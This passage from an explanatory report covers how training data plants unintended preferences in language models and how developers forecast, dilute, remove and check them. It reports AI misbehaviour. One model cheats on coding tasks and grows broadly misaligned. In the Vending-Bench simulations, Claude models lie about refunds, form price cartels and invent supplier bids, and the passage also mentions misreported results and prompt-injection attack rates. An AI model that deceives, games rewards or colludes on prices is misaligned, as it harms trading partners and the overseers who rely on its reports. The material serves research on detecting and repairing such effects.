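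The best forecaster, which scored 0.80, uses two language models and a logistic regression. The first model inspects the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that could corrupt a model. The second reads the report and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each type of failure. The logistic regression then combines four numbers: how often the failure being forecast increased in earlier experiments, the dataset's rating for that failure, the dataset's highest rating for any failure, and how often the model already shows the failure. If all four numbers are average, the forecast is about 12%. If both ratings are one standard deviation higher, the forecast rises to about 48%.

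Much of the forecaster's score of 0.80 comes from knowing which failures are common. The first number alone scores 0.71, better than any of the leading language models. Without the two ratings, the forecaster scores 0.74. Reading the data therefore helps, but less than one might assume from the 0.80.

Three leading language models also scored higher when Chen, Lee and colleagues showed them what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data. Their scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from seeing one weaker model's result. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by fine-tuning one cheap model on a new dataset before training an expensive one.

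GPT-5.6 Sol did well on Ye and colleagues' datasets but no better than chance on these questions, with 48.8% accuracy on an equal mix of both outcomes. This is probably because Ye and colleagues told it that every dataset had an effect and gave it eight options. An auditor has to decide whether an unfamiliar dataset will have any effect, which is much harder.

Even this benchmark is easier than an audit for unstated preferences, because every answer in the datasets designed to cause a failure contains a subtle but identifiable example of that failure. The forecasts also concern multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

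### Dilution in a real training mix

Ye and colleagues used datasets of about 150 examples each, and Chen, Lee and colleagues used datasets of 1,000. In both cases the suspicious data made up all or a large part of the training set. When Chen, Lee and colleagues mixed examples of a failure into real post-training data, the smallest share they tried was 10%.

A much smaller share can matter when users' prompts resemble the examples. In Tülu 3, about 250 rebuttals of false inventions and 220 prompts about the model's identity were enough to cause mistakes, although each group made up less than 0.03% of the data. Murray and colleagues tested for three other habits in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three versions had learned the habits, which included giving very short answers to questions in Malay, though the smallest version showed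 them most consistently.

Unrelated data may more easily mask a weak preference with no such cue. In the log-linear account, 1,000 examples with an average alignment of 0.1 almost always push the model towards owls. Adding 999,000 unrelated examples leaves the expected total at 100 but raises the typical noise from about 32 to 1,000, so the chance of a positive total falls from 99.9% to 54%. This assumes that the unrelated examples are neutral on average. If they lean even slightly towards or away from owls, that lean will decide the outcome.

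When examples from a biased source are mixed into a larger training set, the sample needed to detect the bias grows with the square of the dilution. Suppose the source's examples have an average contrast of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An auditor needs about 225 of them for their average to be three standard errors above zero. If only one example in 1,000 comes from that source, and the rest average zero with the same standard deviation, the overall average falls to 0.00008 and the auditor needs about 225 million examples.

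Developers can usually test the sources of post-training data separately before mixing them, because they assemble that data from known datasets. This precaution works less well for web text, where a biased source may consist of scattered pages that share no label.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond fine-tuning on example answers, because neither collection covers reinforcement learning or pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a controlled experiment that varied the amount of text about AI in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. However, the documents described the behaviour openly, so the experiment doesn't show whether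 pretraining can instil a preference that no document states.

Testing that would take at least two pretraining runs, one with the suspected proxy and one without. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for studying training, lists 33,500 GPU-hours on older A100 chips for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 510 GPU-hours for one with 70 million. An auditor could train about 65 of the smallest models with the GPU-hours needed for one larger run, but models that small may not acquire the same preferences.

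## Removing or balancing a proxy and checking the result

Once retraining has confirmed that part of the data causes an unwanted preference, the developer can change the examples that carry the proxy, or change what the model learns from them. Deleting explicit mentions of the preference can't help, because no example states it.

### Removing, adding or rewording examples

In Tülu 3's training data, formal words are associated with code. The coding dataset supplies 11.4% of all prompts but about 1,700 of the 2,000 that contain "elucidate". Deleting that dataset would remove the association, but it would also remove everything the model learned about coding from those 107,276 prompts.

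A more selective developer could aim for balance. The word stops revealing the coding dataset when that dataset supplies the same share of prompts with the word as of prompts in general. Any one of these changes would achieve that:

| Change | Prompts affected | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete coding prompts that contain the word | About 1,660 | Loses what they taught |
| Add prompts on other subjects that contain the word | About 13,100 | Someone has to write them |
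| Replace the word in coding prompts | About 1,660 | The rewriting may add new patterns |

Deletion affects only 1.5% of the coding prompts here, but "elucidate" is one of many formal words. If half of the coding prompts contained some formal word, deleting enough of them could remove nearly half the dataset. Adding counterexamples would then make more sense, because it weakens the association while keeping the coding practice. Murray and colleagues weakened Tülu 3's habit of denying true claims about inventions this way, by adding examples that confirmed such claims.

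Both deletion and counterexamples require the developer to know the proxy. Nobody knows which features of the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases carried the preference, so counterexamples can't be written for them. It would be easier to replace the paraphrases with ones from a model that wasn't instructed to love dolphins. Deleting only the most suspicious examples can also fail when the signal is spread across many examples, as it was in OLMo 3's preference data.

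### Adjusting a feature

When lenders identify a feature as a proxy, they usually remove it, which makes their predictions worse. Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could cap the recorded length at 15 years, so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants.

Sharma's feature adjuster learns a correction for each applicant. If x is the original feature, the adjusted feature is x + g, where the function g calculates the correction from the applicant's other features. Training looks for the g that minimises

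D(x + g, Z) + λ‖g‖

D measures how well the adjusted feature reveals membership in group Z, using the highest share of group members in any region of the feature. ‖g‖ is the overall size of the corrections, and λ sets the penalty for large ones. The formula has no term for repayment, so it preserves useful information only by keeping the corrections small.

D is hard to minimise directly because a small correction can move an applicant abruptly from one region to the next. Sharma therefore lets each applicant belong partly to several nearby regions and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The lender needs group labels to train the adjuster but not to apply it to new applicants.

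Sharma first tested this on simulated data with a base rate of 20%, where the threshold at B = 19 is 82.6%. In three versions of a feature, group members made up 83% to 95% of the most revealing region, exceeding the threshold. An adjuster built from decision trees cut these shares to between 24% and 28%. When the feature was highly predictive, the adjusted version kept 79% to 90% of the accuracy that removing the feature would have lost, compared with 39% to 67% when the feature was less predictive and removal would have lost little accuracy.

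Sharma adjusted education in the Californian census data, where it had counted as a proxy for "some other race" at B = 3. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the model's gain in AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.

| Version of the education feature | Share of group members in the most revealing region | Gain in AUC over removal |
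|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjuster clearly did better than random noise, but the test was easy because the threshold was 28% and the unchanged feature only just exceeded it.

A more serious problem is that the lending model can undo the adjustment. Suppose an applicant has a 30-year credit history, and the adjuster subtracts 12 years because of the applicant's other features. The lending model receives the adjusted value of 18 along with those other features, so if it is flexible enough to learn the correction, it can add the 12 back. Together, the adjusted feature and the other features contain the same information as before. Sharma promises only to reduce what a single feature reveals,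 so an auditor should follow the adjustment with Feldman and colleagues' test, which predicts group membership from all the features at once.

The nearest equivalent for training data is to rewrite the examples. Language models are very flexible and read the whole text, so they may well recover what the rewriting was meant to hide. The dolphin preference, for example, persisted after the examples were paraphrased. Rewriting can also change the meaning, and Sharma notes that researchers have not extensively tested how faithfully models rewrite text into Standard American English.

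### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in 2025, leaves the training answers unchanged. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then omits it when people use the model. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

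Tan and colleagues also found that inoculation reduced the transmission of traits through subliminal learning. In the owl example, the instruction raised the probability of 347 from 1.0% to 1.1%, and training closed that gap by changing the student. If the student is given the same instruction during training, it already writes 347 in 1.1% of cases, so there is no gap to close.

This holds exactly if the student starts as a copy of the teacher and nobody has filtered the answers. The average training update is then

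Σ P(r | p, s) ∇log P(r | p, s) = Σ ∇P(r | p, s) = ∇1 = 0

where the sum covers all possible answers r, and ∇ stands for the gradient. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total has no gradient. Only random noise from the particular sample remains. Success in this setting is therefore close to guaranteed, and says little about what happens when the developer has only a rough idea of the trait. SALVE, which recovers a system prompt from the data, could suggest the wording.

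Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also worked better as inoculation during training, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without training a model for each.

Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning. Their model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned in other situations. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

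The instruction may also still trigger the trait after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction could bring the misalignment back, even when the prompts meant the opposite. A developer who uses this method has to test many variations of the instruction to see whether they trigger the trait.

### Choosing among equally capable models

Developers can compare these remedies the way lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that does the job about as well as the current one but produces a smaller disparity between groups. Such alternatives often exist because many different models can reach almost the same accuracy. How much accuracy a lender should have to give up is disputed. As Sharma explains, some argue that a lender may reject a less accurate alternative because it doesn't meet the business objective.

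For a language model, the developer can train on several mixes of data and compare both the skill and the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the results for unrequested code look like this:

| Training mix | Score on a coding test | Unrequested code on formal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 20% |
| Coding dataset removed | 54.0% | 4% |
| Formal prompts on other subjects added | 61.6% | 7% |
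| Half of the coding prompts reworded | 61.8% | 11% |

If the developer decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to one point of skill, the mix with added prompts is the best choice. Removing the dataset reduces the habit most but lowers skill by eight points. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that favours the mix they prefer.

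Picking the lowest of several rates also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose ten mixes all produce models that write unrequested code in 12% of answers, and the developer tests each on 400 prompts. The lowest observed rate will be about 9.5% on average, by chance. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on new prompts.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that might try to cheat it. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of the next model, Opus 4.8, which lost some useful skills as a result. Anthropic says it monitors and investigates how training environments affect alignment, but its explanation of this decision includes no experiment or figures.

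The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which created it, had previously caught Claude models lying about refunds and forming price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing than before. In Anthropic's own tests, one measure of overconfidence fell to a tenth of Opus 4.7's level, and Opus 4.8 was the company's first model that never misreported flawed results in a test of that behaviour.

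But Opus 4.8 was much worse at business. These were the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to these two problems. They can't be the whole explanation, because Andon Labs also saw Opus 4.8 leave its machine mostly empty and rewrite the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At the Max setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this made it condense its memory more often and lose more information. The gap between the two models is about $7,900 at Max and $2,200 at High.

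Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable to some prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In a test where the models operated a computer without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5% against Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that removing the adversarial training caused this. That is plausible, but Opus 4.8 did better in a web-browsing test, where 31.5% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 40.0% against Opus 4.7. However, the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which gave Opus 4.8 an advantage.

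Comparing the two models can't show how much of the change in honesty came from removing the business training, because they may differ in many other ways. Isolating its effect would require training a copy of Opus 4.8 with the business training restored. Anthropic's claim that the training contributed still deserves some weight, because the company can inspect its own training and gave up a commercially useful skill over what it found. It is also unclear whether a proxy was involved. If lying to suppliers earned a higher reward, the model learned dishonesty directly from that reward, even though nobody intended it.

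The improvement did not last in later models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 again lied in negotiations, and it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 and invented supplier bids in the process. Yet Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. A model can do well on a broad audit and still lie in one particular setting, so developers should rerun the test that revealed the original problem on each new version.

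Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve the model's business skills while keeping it honest. thezvi likewise argues that a model needs to know about dishonest tactics without using them. One way to teach this would be to add counterexamples in which suppliers cheat and the model is rewarded only for dealing with them honestly.

### Checking the repair

A repair can appear to work because of random differences between training runs. Suppose a developer trains three models on the original data and three on the repaired data, and measures how often each writes unrequested code:

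| Data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Repaired | 9% | 15% | 12% | 12% |

The average fell by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14. A developer who had trained only one model on each dataset could have seen a fall of anywhere from 3 to 13 points.

The final test also needs prompts that were not used to design the repair. If the developer added formal questions about history and cooking, the model may have learned to answer formal questions on those two subjects without code and still write code for formal questions about law. The new prompts should cover other subjects, and some should closely resemble the original training examples, where a conditional habit is most likely to remain. The developer should also test whether the model has learned the skill the data was meant to teach, including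 on requests where code is the right answer.

Finally, another proxy may take over. Coding prompts might be longer than others as well as more formal, so a model that can no longer rely on formality may rely on length. Suppose the rates of unrequested code change like this:

| Prompts | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and short | 32% | 15% |
| Plain and long | 14% | 27% |
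| Equal mix of both | 23% | 21% |

A developer who tested only the formal prompts would report that the repair had cut the habit by more than half, even though the overall rate had barely changed. To find what has replaced formality as a cue, the developer can train a classifier to recognise the coding dataset without using formality. If the classifier still succeeds, other features also identify the dataset, and the developer can test the most predictive ones on the repaired model. An automated search such as SURF can look for cues that the classifier's features don't cover.
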